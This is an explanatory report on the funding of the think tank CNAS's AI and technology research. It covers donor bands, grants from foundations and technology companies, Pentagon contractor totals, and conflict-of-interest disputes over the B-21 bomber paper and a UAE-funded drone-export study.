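# Who funds the AI and technology work of the Center for a New American Security, and the conflict-of-interest criticism

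## CNAS, its donor rules and its published donor list

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies US defense and foreign policy and recommends policy to the government. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell founded it in 2007. On its *Frequently Asked Questions* page, CNAS describes itself as bipartisan and says it has 45 to 50 full-time staff. People often move between CNAS and government. Flournoy left in 2009 to run the Pentagon's policy office, returned as chief executive from 2014 to 2017, and later became chair of the board. The chief executive, Richard Fontaine, once advised Senator John McCain.

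CNAS staff write about export controls on advanced chips, military uses of AI, and rules for the most capable AI models. CNAS receives money from some of the companies that make those chips, weapons and models, from foundations with their own views on AI, and from US and foreign government bodies. Critics therefore accuse CNAS of conflicts of interest, meaning that donors stand to gain or lose from what it recommends, whether or not the money changed the advice.

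CNAS has seven research programs, and AI belongs mainly to one of them, Technology and National Security. According to CNAS's own description, saved by the reference site Longterm Wiki in March 2026, that program's AI work aims to "secure and extend America's AI leadership" through research on governance frameworks, on bottlenecks such as energy and computing infrastructure, and on ways to spread American AI abroad as a counter to China. Two other programs cover related subjects. According to a 2024 CNAS fundraising page, the Defense Program covers military operational concepts and budgets, and the Energy, Economics and Security Program covers US-China economic competition and industrial policy.

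CNAS took in $14.06 million and spent $13.80 million in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024, according to ProPublica's data from Form 990, the yearly tax return of a US nonprofit. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security*, a profile on a website run by a conservative research group, gives the same figures back to 2020. Revenue peaked at $18.7 million in 2022, and spending rose from $8.7 million in 2021 to its 2024 level. CNAS took in more than it spent in each of those five years, for a total surplus of about $14.5 million. Part of that may be money that donors gave for later years, but a surplus probably makes it easier for an organization to lose a donor.

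### The rules on gifts

In its published funding guidelines, CNAS reserves "sole editorial direction and control" over its research, publications and events. The acceptance letter for every gift of $250 or more requires that CNAS keep full control of any content the gift helps pay for. CNAS also promises in the guidelines to use donors' money as they wish. The two promises are compatible if donors may choose the subject but must leave the conclusions to the authors.

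That still leaves donors some influence. Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think tank staff and grant managers, mostly about nuclear policy. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief on think tank funding, cites their finding that generous funders shape the debate by affecting which questions researchers ask and which groups of experts thrive. Some interviewees also described self-censorship. An acceptance letter does little about either problem, because both kinds of influence occur before there is any text to control.

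CNAS takes no institutional positions, so each report carries only its authors' views. A critic who wants to show that CNAS favors a donor has to point to particular reports and people. CNAS also says that it does not lobby and will not represent or advocate for anyone's interests. It limits foreign-funded work to research and scholarship.

The guidelines exclude very few donors. CNAS generally refuses anonymous gifts but makes exceptions for some individuals, and it takes no money from 501(c)(4) groups (a tax category for social-welfare organizations) that engage mainly in politics. It accepts money from companies with a stake in the research. RAND, the largest US defense think tank, is stricter and accepts no project funding or philanthropy from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, according to the Quincy brief. A CNAS spokesman told The Intercept that the think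 tank had returned a $25,000 grant for general support from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022.

Under the last rule, CNAS promises to name every donor of $250 or more in a yearly list on its website, which makes outside checking possible.

US law does not require think tanks to tell the public who their donors are. They must file Form 990, but it shows only broad categories of revenue, along with spending and top salaries. Lobbying firms must register and name their clients, and firms that lobby for foreign governments must also disclose whom they contacted, but a think tank that stays outside those laws has no such duty. Witnesses before House committees must fill out a "Truth in Testimony" form about possible conflicts of interest, though many ignore it, according to the Quincy brief. The Senate has no equivalent. The proposed Think Tank Transparency Act would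 require think tanks to disclose only their foreign government donors, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks* (2026). Disclosing gifts from chipmakers, AI companies and foundations would remain voluntary.

CNAS is open about its donors by the low standards of think tanks. Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, found that 30 of 75 leading foreign policy think tanks disclose nothing about their funding. The Quincy brief gave CNAS four stars out of five for transparency. It awards one star each for publishing a donor list, having no anonymous donors at $10,000 or more, and updating the list every year. Exact dollar amounts earn two more stars, while a list that groups donations into at least four size ranges earns one, so a think tank that doesn't publish exact amounts can score at most four. CNAS also advertises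 a four-star rating from Charity Navigator, but that rating does not measure openness about donors.

### What companies get for their money

Companies can give through a Corporate Partnership Program, which has three levels. CNAS describes the program as a source of general operating support, which it may spend on any of its work.

At $35,000 a year, a company may request two private briefings with CNAS experts, join a series of virtual briefings on breaking policy issues, and work with an assigned CNAS liaison. At $65,000, it may request four private briefings and attend selected private roundtables held by the research programs on particular projects. At $125,000 and above, it may request six briefings, two of them with a member of the executive team. Senior CNAS staff will also speak at the company's internal events if they are available, and the company may nominate an executive to the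 CNAS Board of Advisors, subject to an invitation from CNAS.

A separate Board of Directors governs CNAS, but CNAS says that members of its Board of Advisors contribute actively "to the development of the Center's research". The roundtables also involve companies while a project is under way. These arrangements do not give a company a say over a report's text, but they do give it repeated chances to explain its view of a policy to the people who write about that policy. Competitors and critics who have not paid get fewer chances. Individuals can buy more limited access through the CNAS Council, the center's program for individual donors, where a $10,000 gift carries the right to request one private briefing.

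### Reading the list

CNAS lists its donors in eight bands, from "under $4,999" to "$500,000 and above", instead of giving exact sums. Each list covers a fiscal year from October to September, so "fiscal 2024" means October 2023 to September 2024. When the Quincy Institute updated its figures in March 2026, it treated the 2024 lists as the most recent. CNAS has used the same web page for lists from different years, so anyone quoting from it needs to check the dates at the top.

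The table compares InfluenceWatch's copy of the fiscal 2020 list with CNAS's own fiscal 2024 list. InfluenceWatch's copy leaves out donors below $25,000, so a dash in the 2020 column means only that the donor was not listed at $25,000 or more.

| Donor | Fiscal 2020 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | $500,000+ | $500,000+ |
| Microsoft | $100,000–249,999 | $500,000+ |
| Amazon.com | – | $500,000+ |
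| Amazon Web Services | $50,000–99,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) | – | $500,000+ |
| Google | $100,000–249,999 | $250,000–499,999 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Nvidia | – | $100,000–249,999 |
| Lockheed Martin | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | $50,000–99,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
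| Palantir | $50,000–99,999 | $50,000–99,999 |
| Anduril | – | $50,000–99,999 |
| Scale AI | – | $25,000–49,999 |
| Embassy of Japan | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |
| Taiwan's representative office in Washington | $100,000–249,999 | $100,000–249,999 |

Most of the growth came from technology donors. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all moved into higher bands between 2020 and 2024, while Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin, Palantir and the two Asian governments stayed in the same ones. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that US export controls target, joined the list, as did Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons, and Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models. IBM and the AI software company DataRobot were on the 2020 list but not the 2024 list. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, moved up one band, to $250,000–$499,999.

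Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears in any band for fiscal 2024. CNAS says that it names every donor of $250 or more and allows anonymity only to individuals, so this is good evidence that neither company gave in its own name that year. It does not show whether either company gave in later years, or whether people who work at those companies or have invested in them gave.

### Adding up the bands

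The most thorough outside count comes from the Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database that the Quincy Institute launched in 2025. Quincy is a think tank that campaigns against what it calls an overly militarized foreign policy, so it is not a neutral observer of CNAS. But its figures come from the donor lists that think tanks publish, and anyone can redo the sums. Where a list gives a range, the tracker counts the lower end, which makes its total a minimum.

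The tracker covers donations from foreign governments, the US government and Pentagon contractors. Its list of contractors consists of the 100 largest defense companies by revenue and nine others, including Palantir, General Atomics and Boston Consulting Group.

Applying the method to the fiscal 2024 list gives a total of $1.495 million. Northrop Grumman counts for $500,000. Seven entries in the $100,000 band add $700,000: Boeing, Booz Allen Hamilton, Leidos, Leonardo, Lockheed Martin, RTX, and a gift that CNAS lists as "Neal Blue via General Atomics". BAE Systems, Boston Consulting Group and Palantir, in the next band down, add $150,000. GE Aerospace, General Dynamics, Huntington Ingalls, L3Harris and NEC add $125,000, and Rheinmetall and Textron add $20,000.

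The Quincy Institute's own figure is slightly lower. *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026), its press release for the March update, puts CNAS at $1.42 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024, second only to the Atlantic Council among think tanks that disclose their donors. The $75,000 difference probably comes from decisions about which donors count as contractors. For instance, Blue runs General Atomics, and treating the gift as personal lowers the total by $100,000.

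Either way, contractors supplied at least a tenth of CNAS's revenue that year. If Northrop Grumman gave $500,000, the minimum for its band, and every other company in the sum gave the maximum for its band, the total would be about $2.85 million, or a fifth of revenue. The share could be even higher, because Northrop's band has no upper limit.

InfluenceWatch reproduces the Think Tank Funding Tracker's minimum totals for CNAS from 2019 to 2023, which are $6.665 million from Pentagon contractors, $3.985 million from the US government and $2.805 million from foreign governments. A mirror copy of the tracker dated March 15, 2026 adds another year and shows $8.085 million, $4.935 million and $3.225 million. The copy is not on Quincy's own site, but its numbers are consistent with the press release and CNAS's 2024 donor list. The contractor total rose by $1.42 million, the same amount as in the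 press release. The US government total rose by $950,000, the sum of the four federal entries on CNAS's list. The foreign total rose by $420,000, close to the $425,000 listed from foreign state bodies, counting NATO and state-owned companies as the tracker does.

A 2020 count by the Center for International Policy, another Washington research group, had a similar result. It totaled what 50 think tanks had received from the US government and defense contractors between 2014 and 2019. CNAS came second, with at least $8.946 million, behind RAND, which works directly for the government and received more than $1 billion. CNAS's total averages about $1.5 million a year, compared with about $2.1 million a year for 2019 to 2023 and $2.4 million for 2024 based on Quincy's figures. The two groups may have compiled their lists of contractors differently, and both counts include 2019, so the totals can't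 simply be added together. It is still fairly clear that CNAS's annual funding from these sources rose.

For someone interested in AI, the tracker's main weakness is that it leaves out foundations, individuals and every company not on its list of contractors. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Nvidia together gave CNAS at least $1.55 million in fiscal 2024, counting the lower end of each donation range as the tracker does. This is more than Quincy's total for all the Pentagon contractors. The three groups the tracker follows account for at least about a fifth of CNAS's revenue, so a reader who relies on it alone will miss much of the money that bears on AI policy.

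### What the bands hide

CNAS's donor list is least informative in its top band, "$500,000 and above", because the band has no upper limit. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, reports on its site a grant to CNAS of $5,149,398 over three years for work on AI policy and governance. InfluenceWatch's table of grants shows a $1.92 million payment in 2024 from Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, and a $505,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation in the same year. Open Philanthropy and Carnegie are both in the top band on CNAS's list, so a minimum total counts $500,000 for each.

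The list also does not show whether a contribution was general operating support or a restricted grant, which is money for a named project or program. It does not identify members of the Corporate Partnership Program, and its contribution bands do not match the program's price levels. A company listed at $100,000 to $249,999, such as Nvidia or Meta, may or may not have given the $125,000 required to nominate an advisor.

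Some donors' totals are hard to work out because their money arrives by more than one route. Amazon has two entries in fiscal 2024, one for the parent company and one for its cloud business, which have to be combined. The Pentagon's European Command gave through the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, which is also listed as a donor itself. CNAS has published a separate list, with different donation bands, for its capital campaign to build up its long-term finances. Boeing is listed there at $200,000 to $999,000, and CNAS does not explain on the page whether the annual list includes the same money. Donors to the campaign could direct their gifts to a particular research program.

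Gifts from wealthy individuals can be even harder to trace. InfluenceWatch's table lists $835,250 in 2024 from the National Philanthropic Trust and $332,688 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which a person recommends gifts and the charity holding the account pays them. Neither is on CNAS's fiscal 2024 donor list. CNAS most likely credits the people behind the gifts, which is more informative than naming the intermediary, but outsiders cannot match the payments in the tax records to the names on the list.

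## Finding out who pays for the AI work

CNAS lists its donors by name and donation band but does not connect gifts to projects. Nvidia is on the fiscal 2024 list, but the list does not show whether any of its money paid for research on chips. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which does its own research on AI policy, is also listed without a stated purpose. The period the list covers ended nine months before CNAS received its largest known AI grant.

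Three other kinds of record do connect funding to specific work. Some foundations publish a page about each grant, grantmakers report their payments on their tax returns, and CNAS credits funders on project pages and in some of its reports. These records contain much more information about foundations than about companies.

### Funders' grant pages

The largest known funder of CNAS's AI work is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, partly through Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has made at least seven grants to CNAS for work on AI or technological risk more broadly.

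| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Richard Danzig's work on technological risk |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Outreach on technological risk, led by Danzig |
| October 2020 | $24,350 | Planning for possible AI governance projects |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 | Working group on the risks of military AI |
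| July 2022 | $5,149,398 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| June 2025 | $8,324,325 | AI policy and governance, over three years |

Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, was on the CNAS board. The 2017 grant paid for *Technology Roulette*, a report about the danger of losing control of advanced technologies. Open Philanthropy renewed its support so that Danzig could take the report's ideas to US officials and to security leaders abroad. The table leaves out a $250,000 grant that Open Philanthropy gave CNAS for a report on lessons from COVID-19.

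The last five grants in the table are specifically for AI and total $13,716,004, with the two largest making up 98 percent. The early AI grants had narrow aims. Open Philanthropy paid for planning, then for the work of Scharre, now CNAS's executive vice president, and then for a working group of experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe. Since 2022 it has paid for AI policy research in general, which leaves CNAS to choose the topics but gives outsiders little idea of what the two sides agreed. Good Ventures describes the purpose of the $8.3 million grant only as "work related to artificial intelligence policy and governance".

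The 2025 grant averages $2.77 million a year. That is about a fifth of CNAS's revenue in fiscal 2024 and nearly half of what it spent on salaries that year, based on the tax data in ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc*. The comparison is inexact because the grant dates from June 2025 and fiscal 2024 ended in September 2024. Still, CNAS probably relies on this funder more than it used to. The 2022 grant averaged $1.72 million a year, or 16 percent of CNAS's spending in fiscal 2022, while the 2025 grant averages 20 percent of its larger fiscal 2024 spending.

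These grants are easy to double-count. Databases list the 2025 grant under both Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. The 2022 grant is listed with two amounts. Open Philanthropy first announced it as $4,816,710, while Good Ventures lists it as $5,149,398, a figure updated in April 2024. Payments under the grant also appear in tax records. Adding both amounts to the $3.45 million in payments that Good Ventures reported for 2023 and 2024 would give $13.4 million for a $5.1 million grant.

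Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has made smaller and much more specific grants. Its *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* describes a $156,770 grant to improve how the US government detects and responds to dangerous AI systems. It lists ideas for CNAS to explore, including stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a safety review board, and plans for containing AI incidents. Founders Pledge had earlier funded work on an international agreement about incidents involving autonomous systems. It also advised Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform, to pay for a CNAS workshop and scenario exercise.

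Founders Pledge says it chose CNAS for its record of reaching senior officials, and notes that several former staff members have taken senior national security jobs. So the charity is paying for a chance to influence policy as well as for research. That is a common reason to fund a think tank, but funders rarely state it so plainly.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a large foundation, has funded AI work at CNAS since 2018. It publishes the dates and purposes of its grants to CNAS but not the amounts. In June 2024 it made a two-year grant for a project on US-China competition in emerging technologies, including research on quantum technology and unofficial talks on military AI with Chinese and Russian experts. Carnegie also funded such talks in 2021 and 2023. The 2021 grant and Open Philanthropy's working group on military AI both began in the same month, ran for 18 months, and concerned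 measures to prevent accidental conflict, so the two funders may well have shared the cost of one project.

### Tax returns

Funders' tax returns are more useful here than CNAS's own. Private foundations have to list each grant they pay, with its recipient and purpose, and charities that make grants have to list most of theirs.

Grantable, which makes software for finding grants, has collected many of these entries. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc* lists 82 grants from 32 funders between 2019 and 2024, worth $12.2 million. CNAS reported about $78 million in contributions for fiscal 2019 to 2024, so the grants account for about 16 percent of that. Most of the rest presumably came from companies, governments and individuals, who do not file this kind of return. Grantable has also missed some payments, including two large ones from 2024 that appear in InfluenceWatch's table.

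One of the missing payments was almost certainly part of the 2022 Open Philanthropy grant. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds, paid CNAS $332,688 in 2024, exactly the amount the April 2024 update added to the grant. Good Ventures itself paid CNAS $1,533,869 in 2023 and $1,918,660 in 2024. These three payments leave $1,364,181 of the grant, which could plausibly have been a first installment in 2022, although Grantable has no record of one.

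Tax data also gives amounts that funders leave off their grant pages. Carnegie paid $505,000 in 2024 for the project on US-China competition in emerging technologies and $100,000 in 2023 for the talks on military AI. But the stated purposes can be too vague to use. Founders Pledge gave the purpose of its 2024 grant of $156,774 as to "fund charitable activities", and only the charity's own page identifies it as AI funding. Founders Pledge is also absent from CNAS's fiscal 2024 donor list. It most likely paid in October 2024 or later, in which case CNAS would have put the payment on the next year's list.

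The 2024 payments from Good Ventures, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Founders Pledge and Carnegie's emerging technologies grant total $2.9 million. Some of Carnegie's money went to quantum research, so the total for AI is a little lower. No comparable record connects technology companies' gifts to particular work.

CNAS reported paying Danzig $240,000 on its fiscal 2019 return and $190,000 on the next one, after reporting no pay for him on the fiscal 2018 return. The outside members of the board received nothing in those years. The amounts and timing suggest that Open Philanthropy's earlier grants covered much of Danzig's pay.

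The returns also help explain why CNAS's revenue peaked in 2022. Contributions rose from $11.1 million in fiscal 2021 to $18.2 million in fiscal 2022, when Open Philanthropy made its first multimillion-dollar grant to CNAS. US nonprofits generally record an unconditional multi-year grant in full when the funder commits to it. If CNAS did so, that grant accounts for about two-thirds of the increase. The 2025 grant could produce a similar jump in fiscal 2025, so a single year's revenue is a poor guide to how much CNAS depends on Coefficient Giving.

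### The project page and the reports

On the web page for its main AI project, *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, CNAS thanks Coefficient Giving for making the work possible and names no other funder. The two largest grants very likely pay for this project. Coefficient Giving describes them only as support for AI policy and governance, but none of its other known grants to CNAS is nearly large enough to support work on this scale.

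The project has five lines of work:

- **Risks from advanced AI.** Researchers study dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, loss of control over AI agents, and competition between the US and China.
- **Compute governance.** This means steering AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centers it needs. CNAS wants to preserve the US advantage in this hardware and the leverage that comes with it.
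- **Military AI.** CNAS looks for ways in which military AI systems could fail and for policies that would make them safer.
- **Chinese decision-making.** The aim is to understand how AI could destabilize relations between the US and China, and how US and allied officials could reduce the risk.
- **Economic policy.** Researchers study how AI spreads around the world and how the US could use its economic tools to shape that spread.

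Four CNAS programs share the work: Technology and National Security; Defense; Indo-Pacific Security; and Energy, Economics and Security. The 11 experts on the project page include Scharre and the directors of the defense and economics programs. Coefficient Giving's money therefore reaches more of CNAS than a single technology team. The project page also links to many articles and reports as further reading, but Coefficient Giving did not necessarily pay for them.

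Acknowledgments inside reports are better evidence. Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) thank Coefficient Giving for making *Who Will Make Money on AI?* possible. The paper, from the economics program, is about how AI companies' commercial incentives affect national security. Its recommendations include export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI, more transparency from AI companies, and clearer legal liability when AI causes harm.

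*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, credits Founders Pledge instead. It examines how the federal government should prepare for AI risks, and recommends better protection for AI whistleblowers, a way to review incidents after they happen, and updated plans for responding to them. All three closely resemble ideas that Founders Pledge listed when it described the grant. This does not show that the funder dictated the findings, because CNAS may have suggested those ideas when it applied for the money, and Founders Pledge presented them as options to explore. But CNAS and Founders Pledge had clearly settled the subject, and some likely recommendations, before the research was finished.

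A report that credits one funder may also have had money from another. Two of the three people who wrote *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Janet Egan and Caleb Withers, are also on the staff list of the project that Coefficient Giving supports, so Founders Pledge's $156,770 may have paid for only part of their time. Anyone studying the influence of AI safety funders should therefore check who worked on a report as well as which funder it acknowledges.

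Both reports also direct readers to CNAS's general donor list, but neither identifies which of the companies it discusses give money to CNAS. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* covers a market in which several CNAS donors compete, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and readers have to open the separate list to learn that these companies are donors.

Two reports are too few to show what CNAS usually does. CNAS lists its donors each year and otherwise says only that it may acknowledge them "in other contexts as well", so it has not publicly promised to credit funders in each report. When a report has no funding credit, general operating support may have paid for it, or CNAS may have omitted a specific funder.

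### The money that remains untraceable

Corporate general operating support is the largest gap in the public record. A company does not have to publish its gifts to a think tank, and CNAS does not report how it divides that money among its programs. Even a complete list of restricted grants would not show how much corporate donors contributed to an AI report. If Coefficient Giving pays for a researcher's time and corporate donors help pay for the office and the communications staff, both have supported the report.

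Some foundation money is just as hard to trace. The Smith Richardson Foundation gave CNAS three grants totaling $655,652 in 2024, all labeled general operating support. CNAS also reports income from program services on its tax returns, which usually means fees for work. This income grew from about $450,000 in fiscal 2022 to $1.95 million in fiscal 2024. ProPublica's data does not include the clients' names or the subjects of the work.

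CNAS's capital campaign includes an innovation fund, which adds another step between donor and project. Under the plan, staff apply for money internally, and the chief executive asks the Board of Directors for its views on current and possible projects. Several board members are donors. CNAS lists one, Doug Silverman, in the $250,000 to $499,999 donor range for fiscal 2024. Such overlaps are normal on nonprofit boards, but they give some individual donors a say in how CNAS uses other people's money.

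RAND's AI center also depends on philanthropy. On the center's website, RAND says that donors support much of its research and links to a list of funders, *How We're Funded*. But that list, updated in October 2026, covers the whole organization and does not identify the AI center's donors.

RAND discloses less than CNAS about individual gifts. It names only funders whose support totaled at least $100,000, and it does not give a range for each one. But it separates clients who commission research from donors, and it divides individual donors' gifts into unrestricted and directed ones. It also publishes totals by type of source, including $32.2 million from foundations and $2.9 million from the private sector in fiscal 2025. If CNAS marked each gift as unrestricted or directed, readers could at least see which companies had paid for a particular project.

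RAND also says that Coefficient Giving recommended one of the gifts it received from the National Philanthropic Trust. The same trust paid CNAS $835,250 in 2024, which is the other large payment missing from Grantable's data. That money could also have come from Coefficient Giving, but many donors use the trust, and the amount does not match any known grant.

Labeling a gift unrestricted would not always show what it paid for. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $6 million in August 2024 for its chief executive, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. Matheny gave the money to the Technology and Security Policy Center, a predecessor of RAND's current AI center. A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance team had recommended the gift.

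## Checking the charges over defense contractors and foreign governments

Critics of think tanks often set a donor's name beside a recommendation that would help the donor, and leave readers to infer that one caused the other. Four questions make it easier to judge such a charge:

1. Did the donor stand to gain from the specific recommendation?
2. Could readers learn of the gift from the report itself?
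3. Did people without the donor's money recommend the same thing?
4. Does CNAS also publish advice that goes against its donors' interests?

If the donor had a direct stake and the report did not disclose the gift, CNAS withheld information its readers needed, even if the money did not influence the report. It is harder to establish whether the money did influence it. Influence is less likely if people without such funding reached the same view, or if CNAS also publishes work that would cost its donors money.

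### How money can work without an order

Money can affect research through self-censorship, which some of the people Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed described. A researcher who knows that a contractor pays part of the budget may soften a criticism or choose a safer topic, perhaps without noticing. The donor never has to ask, so there is no email for a journalist to find.

Funders can also choose scholars who already agree with them. A company that makes bombers can give to a think tank where an analyst has wanted more bombers for years. The think tank then has more money for staff and events, while an equally good analyst with the opposite view struggles to find a job. The debate then favors the donor's position, even though everyone involved is sincere.

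In Responsible Statecraft's *American primacy on the menu for big industry donors at CNAS*, Brett Heinz, a critic of CNAS, left open whether companies give to think tanks that share their views or think tanks adopt the views of companies that pay them. Ben Freeman's 2023 report for the Quincy Institute, *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that when news articles about US arms and the war in Ukraine mentioned a think tank, it was usually one whose funders profit from military spending. These think tanks often supported policies that would benefit their funders, without disclosing the connection. Freeman did not try to show that the money caused the advice, so his report also leaves the question open.

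CNAS co-founder Michèle Flournoy has conceded part of the critics' case. "Every funder has intent," she said in 2014, as quoted by Responsible Statecraft, adding that donors give money for a reason. She sees it as the job of a think tank's leaders to keep that bias from entering or constraining the analysis. Her defense therefore depends on how well CNAS does this.

### The B-21 bomber

In February 2021 Heinz and Erica Jung published a report on conflicts of interest at CNAS for the Revolving Door Project, a group that investigates corporate influence on the US government. They timed it to the start of the Biden administration, which had picked more than a dozen people with ties to CNAS. Their lead example was a 2018 CNAS paper that urged the Air Force to buy 50 to 75 more B-21 stealth bombers than it had planned.

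Northrop Grumman makes the B-21 and was one of CNAS's largest donors. The Revolving Door Project's press release for the report, *New Report Finds "Serious Conflicts Of Interest"* (2021), puts the extra sales at $33 billion to $49 billion, or about $650 million per aircraft. Northrop's profit would be much smaller than that revenue, but few recommendations could give a donor a more direct stake.

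Hendrix (2018), in *Filling the Seams in U.S. Long-Range Penetrating Strike*, argued that Chinese and Russian missiles would force US aircraft carriers and refueling tankers to stay too far away for short-range fighters to reach their targets. The Air Force had 158 bombers, but only its 20 B-2s could get through modern air defenses. It planned to buy 100 B-21s and retire the B-2s. A 2015 Mitchell Institute study had estimated that a six-month campaign against Russia would take 258 bombers, and Hendrix thought one against China would take more than 300. He therefore wanted to keep the B-2s, which Northrop also built, and raise the B-21 order to between 150 and 175.

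In the acknowledgments, Hendrix thanks colleagues but names no funder. According to the Revolving Door Project, CNAS had still not added a disclaimer almost four months after someone identified the conflict. CNAS could have reused the disclaimer from its earlier paper *A World of Proliferated Drones* (Sayler, 2015), which told readers that CNAS received funding from some of the organizations mentioned in the paper.

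Other analysts have also called for more B-21s, but the best-known examples are not very independent. The Mitchell Institute belongs to the Air Force Association, which promotes air power. Its analysts later called for a fleet of at least 200, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. On its web page *B-21 Studies and Reports*, Northrop promotes studies by the institute and by another think tank, the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA). CSBA takes money from most of the five largest Pentagon contractors, according to Vlahos (2025), an article in the online magazine UnHerd. These ties don't make the case for more bombers wrong, but they do make agreement among these groups weak evidence that money played no part.

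The paper does better on advice against donors' interests. Hendrix called the Air Force's preference for short-range fighters over bombers a "strategic mistake", referring to the F-22 and F-35, both made by Lockheed Martin, another CNAS donor. He also wanted the Navy to drop its planned tanker drone, a program that went to Boeing, also a CNAS donor. Hendrix seems to have believed what he wrote. The year before, he had published a CNAS paper on bombers, *Higher, Heavier, Farther, and Now Undetectable?* (Hendrix and Price 2017), with a serving Air Force officer who was then a fellow there. But his recommendations still favored the largest defense donor over smaller ones, and a company that wanted more bombers built would have had reason to support someone who sincerely held that view.

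This paper recommends buying more of a donor's aircraft, which does not meet the standard CNAS's leaders had set. Kurt Campbell, the other co-founder, told Congress that CNAS had kept its work clearly separate from its corporate donors. Wikipedia's article on CNAS quotes him as saying that no publication or public advocacy "ever touches on anything that these companies worked on".

When Heinz asked CNAS for comment in 2021, communications officer Cole Stevens pointed to its guidelines and public donor list, and said that CNAS takes no institutional positions and "rigorously adheres to" its independence policy. The reply addresses the charge that Northrop controlled the research, for which Heinz and Jung's press release offers no direct evidence. It does not explain why readers of the bomber paper had to look up Northrop's gifts on a different page.

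Heinz also cited a 2009 report by two senior CNAS officials that praised the work of private military contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. The contractors KBR and DynCorp were CNAS donors at the time, and according to Heinz the report did not mention this.

### The United Arab Emirates and drone exports

In the best-documented case, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed in 2016 to pay CNAS $250,000 for a private study of the Missile Technology Control Regime. The regime is an agreement among 35 countries to limit exports of missiles and drones. Members are supposed to refuse almost all sales of missiles or drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, including the large armed drones that the UAE wanted from the United States.

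The Intercept's *Hacked Emails Show UAE Building Close Relationship With D.C. Think Tanks* (2017) describes the exchange, based on hacked emails of the UAE ambassador, Yousef al-Otaiba, which unidentified hackers passed to reporters. In June 2016 Flournoy, then CNAS's chief executive, sent Otaiba a proposal to study the costs and benefits for the UAE of joining the agreement. In July she named the price and signed an invoice. Ilan Goldenberg, who ran CNAS's Middle East program, asked for the second installment in November and delivered the study in February 2017. Otaiba thanked them in May, wrote that the study would "help push the debate in the right direction", and noted that some drone manufacturers were pushing for a similar conclusion.

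This was closer to a consulting job than a donation. CNAS listed the embassy among its donors, but the list did not show that the embassy had ordered a study.

In June 2017 CNAS published *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), a paper on drone exports for the new Trump administration. It recommended that the government loosen export limits, including by allowing sales of armed drones to close partners that accept rules on their use, and interpret the missile agreement more flexibly. The paper argued that US refusals to sell had sent buyers to China, and it listed the UAE among the countries that had bought armed Chinese drones. The acknowledgments do not mention UAE money.

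The private study and the public paper addressed slightly different questions. According to Inkstick's *Think Tanks Under the Foreign Influence*, the private study made the case for the UAE to join the agreement. The public paper does not recommend this, but looser US rules would have helped the UAE whether or not it joined.

Neal Urwitz, a CNAS spokesman, confirmed to The Intercept that the payment had been made and said that the research "also supported an already ongoing CNAS project on drone proliferation policy". The public paper describes itself as the culmination of CNAS's two-year drone project. UAE money therefore almost certainly supported research behind a public recommendation that would benefit the UAE, and readers of the paper had no way to tell.

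Urwitz also said that both studies contained the scholars' own views and complied with the independence policy. He said that CNAS had disclosed the UAE's support on its website and in testimony to Congress, and had taken no UAE money before 2016. The drone project had begun by June 2015, so the UAE did not start it, but the later payment could still have affected the project's conclusions.

Many others supported more exports. In April 2017, 22 members of Congress from both parties asked President Trump to allow sales of large Reaper drones to Jordan and the UAE, according to Catalano Ewers and colleagues. But in a 2014 Council on Foreign Relations report, *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation*, Micah Zenko and Sarah Kreps warned that armed drones make governments readier to use force and could make conflict more likely. The council also takes money from Pentagon contractors, so such funding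 does not always lead to advice in favor of arms sales.

The Revolving Door Project said in a press release that CNAS published some of the private study's findings "after receiving approval from the Emirati embassy". That claim needs more support, because The Intercept, which broke the story, reported only that Otaiba had praised the study. Approval would be much more serious than a failure to disclose, since it would suggest that CNAS had given a donor a say over its publications.

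The UAE also paid for a 2017 trip there for think tank experts, which Goldenberg helped organize. The embassy's public relations firm put the group's business class fares at about $150,000. CNAS confirmed that its experts had gone on two such trips and called them fact-finding missions.

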